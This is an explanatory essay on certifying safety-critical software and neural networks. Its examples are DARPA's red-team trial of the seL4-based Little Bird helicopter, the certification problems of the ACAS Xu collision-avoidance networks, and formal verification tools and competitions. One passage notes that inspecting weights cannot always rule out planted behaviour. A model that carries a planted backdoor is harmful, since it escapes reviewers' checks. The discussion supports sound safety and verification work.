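They used Ivory, a language that generates restricted C code, for the rewritten parts. Ivory enforces conventions like those in JPL's standard, so its programs can't allocate memory while running or do arithmetic on pointers. This prevents memory errors but doesn't show that a program works as intended. The engineers also rewrote part of the flight computer's software in Ivory, but kept its commercial operating system, VxWorks, which nobody had formally verified. They accepted an unverified operating system there because outsiders could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer.

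The red team then received the design documents, source code and object code, and DARPA gave it six weeks to break in. It failed, so DARPA gave it full control of the virtual machine that ran the camera. The team could then disrupt the camera and send false data to the mission software, which checked the data before using it. The team could not reach the other parts of the system.

In February 2017 the attacks took place in flight, with people on board. In one, malicious camera software was meant to change the helicopter's route and send it into forbidden airspace. In the other, a virus on a USB device was meant to spread from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission computer. Both attacks failed. In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the red team reported finding no memory corruption and no breach of isolation in the formally verified components.

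The engineers had excluded some attacks from the start. Nobody can stop an enemy from jamming a radio link, and the helicopter obeys any command from an authorised user, even a command that would crash it. An attacker who stole an authorised user's identity could give the same commands.

Anderson's objection to tiger teams also applies here, since six weeks of failed attacks don't show that a system is secure. The contrast with the original software, which attackers compromised within an hour, is better evidence that the rebuilding helped. But the engineers changed the architecture, the language and the authentication as well as the kernel. Nobody attacked the same design on an unverified kernel, so the trial can't show how much the proof contributed.

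DARPA goes too far in claiming that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's partition. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the link between the kernel's theorems and the security of the whole aircraft was informal. When the article appeared, the proofs for versions of seL4 that can host virtual machines covered functional correctness but not yet integrity. Of those versions, only the one for 64-bit Arm now has proofs of both integrity and confidentiality.

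### Reading the specification instead of the code

A refinement proof spares reviewers from checking the code line by line, but somebody still has to check that the specification describes the right behaviour. The proof therefore saves work if the specification is shorter or simpler than the code. When both are written in the proof language, seL4's abstract specification is a third as long as the C code, and it uses sets and lists where the code manipulates pointers. The executable specification is almost as long as the code, so proving only that the code matches that specification would save reviewers much less work. The proof is far longer than the code or either specification, but a small program can check it, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

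Additional proofs can further reduce how much a reviewer has to read. With the integrity theorem, a reviewer who wants to know what the camera software can alter needs only the access policy, which for a system like the Little Bird's comes from a diagram with a few boxes and arrows. But the running system has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a mistake in any one of them could open an unintended channel, which the kernel would allow, as its specification requires. To prevent this, the team used a tool that generates the objects and capabilities from the diagram and proves that they match it.

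If the specification is wrong, code proved to match it will be wrong in the same way. Klein and colleagues concede this, but point out that the proof still rules out whole classes of error, such as invalid pointers. As in the SHOLIS project, the proof work also exposed mistakes in the specifications. The step between the two specifications led to about 500 changes, about half of which corrected mistakes in the algorithms or design. The proof would not detect an error that appears in both specifications.

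A specification can also be correct but too weak for a reviewer's purpose. seL4's abstract specification always permits the scheduler to choose the idle thread, so a scheduler that never ran anything else would satisfy it. The team deliberately left this choice open and settled it in the executable specification. But a reviewer who read only the abstract specification would have no reason to believe that an urgent task ever runs.

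Some components had no specification of correct behaviour. Boeing's engineers relied on isolation to limit what the camera software could reach, without proving that it identifies objects correctly. Isolation works however badly the software behaves, but it can't show that the camera's data is true. The mission software therefore has to decide whether to accept the data, and a false but plausible reading may pass its checks.

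## A collision-avoidance network held to the rules for code

Unlike the Little Bird's camera software, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has a specification of correct behaviour. This makes it a fair test of whether trained neural networks can meet the rules for code. Its designers first worked out what advice it should give in 120 million situations and stored the results in a table. They then trained networks, each small enough to print out, to reproduce the table.

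### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a turn to the left or right at either 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how the original version chose an advisory. Seven quantities define an encounter: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers divided each quantity into steps, giving 120 million combinations, and calculated a score for each advisory in each one. In flight, the program looked up the nearest combination and issued the advisory with the best score.

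The table therefore holds 600 million scores. It takes up about 2.4 gigabytes, even after its designers reduced it from a version 180 times as large. Julian and colleagues wanted a version under 120 megabytes so that it could run on older aircraft computers. They trained a single neural network that needed 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. To recover the speed, they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine time steps and five previous advisories. The program runs only the network that matches the current combination, with the five remaining quantities as its inputs.

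*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) analyses a version in which each network has five inputs, six layers of 50 ReLU units, and five outputs. (The version Julian and colleagues describe has 45 units per layer.) Each unit has a separate weight for every unit in the previous layer, plus one constant.

| Connection | Weights | Constants | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to first layer | 5 × 50 = 250 | 50 | 300 |
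| Between the six layers | 5 × 50 × 50 = 12,500 | 250 | 12,750 |
| Last layer to outputs | 50 × 5 = 250 | 5 | 255 |
| Total | 13,000 | 305 | 13,305 |

The 45 networks together have 598,725 parameters, about a thousandth of the number of scores in the table.

A ReLU unit is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. For any pattern of on and off units, the network computes five linear formulas, which a reviewer could check by hand. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Five inputs can't produce all of them, because 50 units can divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions. Six such layers could still have up to 2,369,936⁶ patterns, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸.

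### What the inference code passes

The inference code for one of these networks needs only a few lines:

```
for (layer = 0; layer < 7; layer++) {
    for (i = 0; i < size[layer + 1]; i++) {
        sum = constant[layer][i];
        for (j = 0; j < size[layer]; j++)
            sum = sum + weight[layer][i][j] * value[layer][j];
        if (layer < 6 && sum < 0)
            sum = 0;
        value[layer + 1][i] = sum;
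    }
}
```

The array "size" holds the fixed numbers 5, 50 (six times) and 5. A reviewer applying JPL's ten rules would object to little in the code. It has no recursion, goto statements or function pointers, and it is much shorter than a page. Every loop has a fixed limit, and the multiplication runs exactly 13,000 times whatever the inputs. At four bytes per number, the parameters take 53 kilobytes and the values of the units another 1.2 kilobytes, all of which the program can reserve at start-up. Programmers can add assertions that each input lies within its permitted range.

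The running time is also easy to work out. If each multiplication and addition takes ten cycles on a processor running at 100 million cycles per second, one pass through the network takes about 1.3 milliseconds. With up to 30 intruders and uncertain sensor readings, ACAS Xu may need hundreds of passes for each advisory. Three hundred passes would take about 0.4 seconds of the one second available.

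The output is also repeatable, because the program performs the same operations in the same order every time. Non-determinism therefore does not explain the difficulty with ACAS Xu, although Zietsman argues that it is why DO-178C breaks down for AI systems. Chatbots that choose their words partly at random are non-deterministic, but Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a trained model's outputs are not random or unpredictable in this sense.

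ACETONE, one of the tools engineers have built to generate such code for certification, produces C code for neural networks on single-core processors. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) extends it to multi-core processors and checks the results by analysing the worst-case running time.

But a reviewer who has approved this code knows almost nothing about what the drone will do. Suppose someone sets all 13,000 weights to zero and chooses the last five constants so that "clear of conflict" always has the best score. The program text would stay the same and pass every check above, but the drone would never turn to avoid anything.

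### What happens when reviewers turn to the weights

Under the Air Force's rules for data files, the weights would need the same review as the code.

| Rule | Inference code | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions (JPL) | Can check the range of every input | Nobody knows what a unit in the third layer ought to compute, so nobody can write an assertion about it |
| Traceability (DO-178C) | Each line traces to the formula for a layer | No weight traces to a requirement |
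| Structural coverage (DO-178C) | One test can achieve all of it | The same test uses every weight |
| Single-purpose components (Air Force) | The code only does arithmetic | Each unit contributes to all five scores |
| No unused code (Air Force) | Statement coverage shows that none is left | "Unused" has no clear meaning |
| Review of changes (Air Force) | Reviewers can see which lines changed | Retraining changes nearly every number |

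**Traceability.** One sensible requirement is that the system advise a strong right turn if an intruder is close and approaching from the left. To trace this requirement in ordinary code, a reviewer would look for the branch that handles the case. In the network, the score for a strong right turn depends on all 50 units in the last layer, each of which depends on all 50 in the layer before, so no weight can be traced to this requirement in particular. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), an Airbus-led survey, concludes that traceability therefore can't show that an implementation is complete. Tracing from the network back to its requirements fails too. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report by specialists from aircraft manufacturers, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), notes that engineers can extract a network's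 weights and connections, but that these do not describe its intended behaviour.

Researchers have tried other ways to connect a trained network to its requirements. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed tracing requirements to the training data, but a reviewer whose comments appear in its appendix objected that this gives no confidence that the trained network meets them. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a study of a network that reads airport signs, treats the trained model itself as the low-level requirements and software architecture. Reviewers can then check that the code implements the model faithfully, but they still have to connect the model to the high-level requirements. The traceability problem matters less at level D, where the trace from code to requirements is not an objective, and *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne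 Applications* (2022) found that it does not prevent compliance there.

ACAS Xu has one requirement that engineers moved from the weights into code. The designers did not want the system to end an alert too early. If the previous advisory was a turn, and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other by flying straight on, the table therefore lowers the score for "clear of conflict". This produces a sudden drop in the scores, which the networks reproduced badly. Julian and colleagues took the penalty out of the training data and had ordinary code apply it afterwards:

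dx = v_int cos ψ − v_own

dy = v_int sin ψ

t = −ρ (dx cos θ + dy sin θ) / (dx² + dy²)

d = √((ρ cos θ + t dx)² + (ρ sin θ + t dy)²)

Here ρ is the distance to the intruder, θ its bearing and ψ its relative heading, v_int and v_own are the speeds of the two aircraft, t is the time to the closest approach, and d is the distance at that moment. A reviewer can trace each line to the requirement and compare the 4,000-foot limit with the design documents. The reviewer may also notice that the denominator is zero if both aircraft fly at the same velocity, so the program must handle that case separately. Nobody could have identified the numbers that implemented the penalty while it was in the weights.

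**Structural coverage.** The inference code has a single "if" statement, which runs for every unit and every output. In one pass, some units are usually on and others off. If one of the five scores is also negative, a single test satisfies even MC/DC, the coverage measure for level A. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise say that one test case can achieve 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. *Runway Sign Classifier* left out structural coverage for a similar reason, calling it unrepresentative. In an ordinary program, a secret branch shows up as a statement that no test has run, but a network can contain equally unwanted behaviour even with full coverage.

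Testers could instead count the patterns of on and off units that their tests produce. The table has about 2.7 million states for each of the 45 networks, so testing every state would produce at most that many patterns per network, while up to 10³⁸ may exist.

**Single-purpose components.** Every unit in the network's last layer has a weight for each of the five scores, so the units that recommend a left turn also affect the score for a right turn. Changing the training data for some encounters also affects others. When Julian and colleagues removed the early-ending penalty from the training data, the networks became more accurate over the whole table, including where the penalty had never applied.

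An experiment on the earlier, single large network shows the same thing. Julian and colleagues removed the connections with the smallest weights, 2% at a time, and retrained the network after each step. The changes in its advice were "sporadic and global". They were minor with 40% of the connections gone, but at 60% the error rate had doubled, and at 80% the advice was drastically different. Removing connections does not by itself give the remaining ones separate functions, though later researchers have trained much sparser networks, hoping that people could read them.

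**Unused parts.** The 40% of connections that were removed were not necessarily unused, because the network was retrained after every removal and the remaining weights may have adjusted to compensate. Even a small weight slightly changes the sum whenever the unit before it is on, and a small change can decide between two advisories with nearly equal scores. "Unused" has a definite meaning only in extreme cases, such as a weight of exactly zero or a unit that is off for every permitted input. Tests can't establish that a unit is always off, because one that stayed off in every test may turn on in flight. Cryptographic theory also shows that inspecting a network's weights cannot always rule out planted behaviour, which matters to reviewers who have to look for sabotage.

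Katz and colleagues found an input for which one of the networks disagreed with the table. The discrepancy had also appeared in simulations, and the plan was to correct it by retraining. In ordinary code, a programmer would change the faulty branch, and reviewers would examine that branch and whatever depends on it. Retraining adjusts all 13,305 parameters together, so a comparison of the old and new files shows thousands of differences but not which ones corrected the fault. Engineers could freeze most of the network and retrain only the last layer, but each weight in that layer still affects a score whenever the unit feeding it is active.

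### Size, training and the missing specification

These failures have different causes, and size is the least important one for ACAS Xu. The seL4 team proved an 8,700-line program correct. One ACAS Xu network fills about 30 pages at 450 numbers to a page, but reading them all would not help a reviewer.

A network built by hand can be perfectly readable. Let x be the difference in altitude between two aircraft, and suppose that a program needs the vertical distance between them, whichever is higher. Two ReLU units are enough:

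distance = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If the intruder is 300 feet above, the first unit gives 300 and the second gives 0. If it is 300 feet below, the two results swap. All four weights (1 and −1 going in, 1 and 1 coming out) trace to the requirement. An engineer could build a network with 13,305 parameters from documented pieces like this one, and a reviewer could check it piece by piece. So ACAS Xu's lack of traceability and single-purpose parts comes from training, which optimizes the accuracy of outputs but not the separation of functions. Size makes the problem worse, because a reviewer could work out by algebra what two trained units do, but not what a network this large does.

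Coverage is also lost because the program does the same arithmetic for every input, so one test executes all the code, even in the hand-built network. With two units, testers could still cover every pattern that matters by testing both altitudes, above and below, but 300 units produce too many patterns to test.

For many other networks, the hardest problem is the lack of a specification. AVSI asks what the specification would be for recognising a pedestrian or a car. Vidot and colleagues make the same point about runways, whose appearance varies with the weather, the light and the sensor. Developers instead use millions of images, hoping these will supply what the written requirements leave out. A reviewer of such a network can't trace its parts and often can't say what the correct output would be for an image outside the collection.

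ACAS Xu does not have this problem, because the table gives the right answer for every state it contains. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) used this property to correct the errors of networks trained for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems modelled on early prototypes of the ACAS X family. They ran each network on every state in its table and saved the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. In operation, the program rounds the sensor readings to the nearest state, looks for a saved correction, and runs the network only if there is none.

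| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| States per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined program agrees with the table at every state, and a reviewer can confirm this without understanding the network's weights. The method would also work with a badly trained network, though the list of corrections would be longer. But it requires a complete, finite table, which nobody has for runway images. Christensen and colleagues also warn that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states per network, so the sizes they report don't indicate how large a finished product would be.

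### The table was unreadable too

Defenders of the networks can point out that nobody read the 600 million scores in the original table, which the Air Force would also have counted as software. If reviewers could accept that table, it seems unfair to reject a file a thousandth of its size.

The individual numbers are very different, however. Each entry in the table is the score of one advisory in one situation, and a reviewer can look up any situation and see what the system will do there. A wrong entry affects only the encounters that the program rounds to that state. The designers also calculated the entries by a known method, dynamic programming, which in its basic form makes every score satisfy an equation:

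score(s, a) = reward(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × best score(s′)

The reward is the immediate value of advisory a in state s, and it is low if the aircraft come too close or the alert is unnecessary. P is the probability that state s′ follows, and the sum covers every state that could follow. A reviewer can choose any entry, recompute it from the states that follow, and compare the result with the value in the table. This requires the full table, since the thinned version omits many of those states. No comparable check exists for a weight, which has no meaning apart from the other 13,304 numbers.

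Still, the objection is partly right. Correct entries do not guarantee that the advice makes sense over a whole encounter. Julian and colleagues found that the existing table often gave split advisories, in which the system declares the conflict over and then issues another turn, so its scores had to change. Reviewers also can't tell from the equation whether the designers chose sensible rewards or modelled other pilots realistically. The table does much better than the networks on the tests of traceability and local change, but its reviewers still needed simulations to find out how it behaves.

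### Generated code and human pilots

Reviewers also accept code that tools generate from engineers' diagrams, although it can be very hard to read. By analogy, the training data and training program might count as the network's source code, and the weights as its object code. The comparison has some merit, because an independent team can repeat the training on the same equipment and check that it produces the same file, provided the developer has recorded every setting and random number. A match would show that nobody had swapped the weights, much as the Air Force's bit-for-bit comparison does for a compiled program.

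A code generator, however, translates each block of a diagram into particular lines of code, and the result is supposed to do what the diagram prescribes. Training provides no such correspondence between the data and the network. The single large network gave a different advisory from the table in 2.02% of states, about 2.4 million, an error rate no reviewer would accept from a code generator. Reviewers also can't tell from the data which states the network will get wrong, because this depends on how the training program measures error. With the usual measure, the large network reproduced the table's turn advisories 72–74% of the time. When Julian and colleagues used the same table but penalised errors more heavily if they could change which advisory scored best, the figure rose to 90–94%. Chance also affects the results. Christensen and colleagues trained every network five times on identical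 data, and the number of mistakes varied from run to run.

The objection about human pilots is harder to answer. Authorities license pilots on the basis of training, examinations and supervised flights, although nobody can trace a pilot's decisions to individual neurons. A network can undergo far more testing than any pilot. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final ACAS Xu networks had a near mid-air collision rate of 1.451 in 10,000, compared with 1.472 for the table. If every encounter counted equally, that is 1,451 near-collisions against 1,472, a difference small enough to be chance. The networks reversed the direction of their turns more often, in 3.1% of encounters instead of 2.7%, but overall they performed about as well as the table.

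But passing an examination is better evidence about a person than about a network. An examiner can assume that a pilot who handles an intruder at 10,000 feet will not do something absurd at 10,010, because people resemble one another and examiners have long experience of how they fail. AVSI cites research in which changes to sensor data too slight for people to notice made a trained system perform worse. Good averages can also hide dangerous cases. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports a formal analysis of complete encounters that found the compressed system unsafe, despite the good results in simulation.

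Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has adopted a principle against treating AI as a person. The agency holds the designers and developers accountable and expects them to show that an AI system's decisions trace to requirements, which nobody asks of a pilot. Another reason for the stricter standard is that every drone with the same weights will make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas pilots make different mistakes and a second pilot may catch the first one's error.

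## Formal proofs about collision-avoidance networks

A reviewer can't trace ACAS Xu's weights to its requirements, but the weights are exact numbers. What the network does over a whole range of inputs is therefore a mathematical question, and a tool can sometimes answer it with a proof. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the usual form of the property to prove:

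if x is in D_in, then f(x) is in D_out

Here f is the network, D_in is a set of inputs, and D_out is the set of acceptable outputs. For ACAS Xu, D_in might contain every encounter with a close intruder straight ahead, and D_out might contain every set of scores in which "clear of conflict" does not have the best score. The proof doesn't require anyone to know what a particular unit does.

A network of ReLU units always finishes after the same number of steps, so Rice's theorem is not an obstacle. A tool can eventually settle any question of this form, but it may take far too long.

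### Intervals and cases

The simplest method is to push intervals through the network, as Astrée does with code. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLU units and one output, and suppose that the output has to stay positive:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = a − b + 0.5

| Quantity | Interval |
|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 to 2 |
| a | 0 to 2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −1 to 1 |
| b | 0 to 1 |
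| y | −0.5 to 2.5 |

The lower limit for y combines the smallest a, 0, with the largest b, 1. But a is 0 only if both inputs are 0, and b is 1 only if x₁ is 1, so the two never occur together. The interval is too wide to show whether y stays positive.

The tool can tighten it by splitting the second unit into its two cases:

| Second unit | Condition | y simplifies to | Interval for y |
|---|---|---|---|
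| On | x₁ ≥ x₂ | 2x₂ + 0.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Off | x₁ < x₂ | x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

In both cases y is at least 0.5, so the property holds for every permitted input. The first unit needs no split because its sum is never negative.

Larger networks rarely simplify this neatly. But once the tool has fixed every unit as on or off, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and standard methods solve those quickly. The number of cases, however, can double with every unit that the intervals leave undecided. Developers therefore put much of their effort into better bounds, which can settle a unit without splitting it into two cases. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) distinguishes complete verifiers, which may need exponentially many splits, from incomplete ones, which use quicker approximations and sometimes can't give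 an answer.

### Why exact checking is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that finding an input that violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but a fast method for finding one would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody knows such a method. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, agreed with the conclusion but found and repaired flaws in the proof.

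The problem is in NP because a proposed solution can be a list of which units are on. A computer can then quickly check whether any input fits that list and violates the property. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing the input itself, but they did not show that a suitable input could always be written with a manageable number of digits.

To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, one can turn a known hard puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, gives a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can evaluate this clause:

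clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r))

If at least one of the three parts is true, the ReLU gives 0 and the clause is 1. If all three are false, the ReLU gives 1 and the clause is 0. The network adds up the clause values, so with 20 clauses the total reaches 20 only if the choice satisfies every one.

The inputs could also be fractions, so the network needs a check that excludes them. For an input p between 0 and 1, ReLU(p − ½) + ReLU(½ − p) is the distance from ½, which equals ½ only if p is 0 or 1. The check that Katz and colleagues used accepted values in the middle. A tool that could quickly find violations in every network could then quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

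Restricting the network's shape does little to make the problem easier. Sälzer and Lange showed that it stays hard with one hidden layer, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves the same for networks with one input and layers four units wide. Proving that a property holds for every input means showing that no violation exists, which *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classes as coNP-complete. But if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, Sälzer and Lange's argument gives a fast method however many weights the network has. These results concern the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to check than one built to encode a puzzle.

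### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex, a tool by Katz and colleagues, could handle the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. Reluplex treats the sum entering a ReLU and the value leaving it as two separate variables, and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. It then corrects the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into cases only after correcting that unit five times. After it had split about 10% of the units, the tightened bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

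The team tested ten properties. Some apply to most of the 45 networks, others to a single one.

| | Property in plain words | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are good) | Held in 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | Held in 1, failed in 35 | 23 |
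| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | Held in 42 | 8 |
| 4 | The same if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the drone | Held in 42 | 3 |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Held | 5 |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the network advises "clear of conflict" | Held | 50 |
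| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer | – |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | Failed | 11 |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the network advises a strong left turn even after a weak right turn | Held | 28 |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the network advises "clear of conflict" (a different network from 6) | Held | 6 |

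The hours are totals for the networks whose checks gave an answer. The team later judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable, because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The failure of property 8 was the known disagreement between one network and the table.

The plain wording makes some of these results sound broader than they are. Property 5 applies only when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and about 11 to 23 degrees to the left. The intruder's heading must also fall within a range of 0.005 radians, less than a thousandth of a full circle, almost directly opposite to the drone's. The proof covers every combination of values in that region but no encounter outside it. A reviewer therefore has to read each property's numerical limits and look for encounters that none of the ten properties covers.

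The properties also concern one piece of advice at a time, so they don't show that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision. The later analysis of complete encounters found the compressed system unsafe.

### The Boeing network that did not turn away

Unlike ACAS Xu's developers, who had a table of correct advice, Boeing trained a collision-avoidance network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in simulation and receives rewards and penalties. The network had two layers of 64 ReLU units and one output, the rate of turn. After Boeing had flown it in an experiment with two light aircraft, Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace and two colleagues analysed it with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Cofer (2023) summarises the results in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

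The aircraft were supposed to stay at least 2,000 metres apart. The team checked whether the network's next action would reduce the distance when it was exactly 2,000 metres. They did not try to prove separation for a whole flight, because that would have meant analysing the network together with the aircraft's motion, a problem that no algorithm can solve in general.

The rate at which the distance changes involves cosines, which Marabou could not handle. But if both aircraft fly at the same speed and the angles lie between 0 and 180 degrees, the condition reduces to a comparison of two angles. The distance shrinks if

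ω > ψ

where ω is the angle through which the aircraft turns in the next second and ψ is the intruder's heading relative to its own. In other words, with an intruder to the right, the aircraft gets closer if it turns right by more than the intruder is heading away. The aircraft can turn at most 3 degrees in a second, so the team considered only relative headings within 3 degrees, where the network's choice makes a difference.

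Marabou found violations for every direction to the intruder that the team sampled. The team also wrote down the expected behaviour in six ordinary encounters, and the network violated it in all but one, in which the two aircraft flew side by side in the same direction. Cofer lists the network's failure to turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance as unintended behaviour. At one of five inputs tested for stability, a change of 0.02 in the scaled inputs was enough to change a strong left turn to a right turn.

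The violations expose a likely gap in training, since the simulation seldom produced the situations in which they occurred. Flight tests had not shown this gap, and full structural coverage would not have either. Engineers can add the violating inputs to the next round of training. A violation at 2,000 metres is not a collision, though, and the network might have corrected itself a second later.

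### The state of the art in 2026

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The latest results come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. These are some of them:

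| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties above |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state within stated limits |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays within a range, or moves in the expected direction, when sensor readings change |
| Electricity grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | The plan breaks physical limits by no more than a tolerance |
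| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when pixels change slightly |

Each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems had a time limit of 116 seconds, whereas Reluplex had taken 50 hours on property 6 alone. The 18 problems about VGG-16, the largest network, had an average limit of 20 minutes. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182. It must have solved some of the VGG-16 problems, because its score was too high for it to have failed every problem in any group.

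A proof gets easier as the set of inputs gets smaller, because fewer units remain undecided, and some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. Results on these problems therefore don't show that tools can now prove whatever engineers need about networks with 138 million weights. The competition's vision transformers, which belong to the same family of designs as language models, had at most 76,000 parameters and classified only about 60% of images correctly.

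Developers can also train networks to be easier to prove things about, but this makes them less accurate. One such classifier labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66% of the images, the winning tool could also prove that the label stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 labelled 57.2% correctly, and the tool could also prove that the label stays the same under those changes for 35.5%.

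A verifier can contain errors, and a wrong "proved" result would mislead reviewers. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one such answer. Vibecheck, which came second, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code. In the long term, the organisers want to require every tool to output proofs that a separate program can check. As with seL4, reviewers would then have to trust only the checker, whether a person or an AI wrote the tool.

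Where proof takes too long, engineers can estimate the failure rate from samples. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certificates based on such estimates for AI regulation. They report that an exact count of failures near chosen inputs took hours on ACAS Xu networks and did not finish within 24 hours on slightly larger ones. The statistical method came within 1% of the exact figures in under 16 minutes. That accuracy may be enough for many products, but it falls far short of what a claim of one failure in a billion hours requires. The method also assumes that certain scores follow a normal distribution, and samples provide the least evidence about the extreme values where rare failures lie.

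### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most of these proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results. In exact arithmetic, (1 + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 is 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it is 0, because the format can't represent 16,777,217 and rounds it down to 16,777,216. A network that depended on such a sum could violate a property in flight even though the proof showed that it held. Rounding errors in real networks are usually much smaller, but they accumulate over thousands of multiplications and depend on the order in which the processor adds the results.

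This problem affected the 2025 competition, where the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026 the organisers therefore ran every reported violation in one fixed software environment. If the output missed the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported it still received full points. The result did not count against a tool that had proved the opposite, so two contradictory answers could both earn full points.

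The verifier's arithmetic is a second source of error. Reluplex used floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It regularly measured the accumulated error and rebuilt its equations if the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer. Some newer tools account for rounding. PyRAT's developers say that the tool, which came third in 2026, gives results that remain valid for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

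A proof can also withstand rounding error if it leaves a margin. In the small example above, y is never below 0.5, so a rounding error of a millionth could not make it negative. If engineers can bound the rounding error on the flight computer, they can use the verifier to prove the property with a margin larger than that bound. Rounding error most threatens proofs where two advisories have almost equal scores.

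### Properties that nobody can write down

An engineer can describe "close and straight ahead" with a few inequalities, but nobody knows which inequalities among the thousands of pixel values in a camera image mean "there is a runway". Cofer considers networks that read such images the hardest to verify, because of their size and their requirements.

Researchers therefore usually prove stability instead. For an image with a known label, they prove that the network gives the same label to every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel. This rules out failures caused by changes too small for a person to notice. But the proof applies only to the neighbourhood of that image, and if the label was wrong, it shows that the network gives the same wrong label throughout that neighbourhood.

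The neighbourhoods are often tiny. In one group of VNN-COMP problems about indoor robots, the camera moves by up to a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Two successive frames from a landing aircraft would differ by far more.

The same difficulty arises with language. In one group of problems, a network has to recognize sentences in which a user asks whether a chatbot is human, or asks for medical advice. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network with 128 hidden units classifies. The researchers generated paraphrases of a sentence, found the smallest box containing their numbers, and asked the tools to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover the model that produces the numbers. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, and the box may contain sentences with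 a different meaning.

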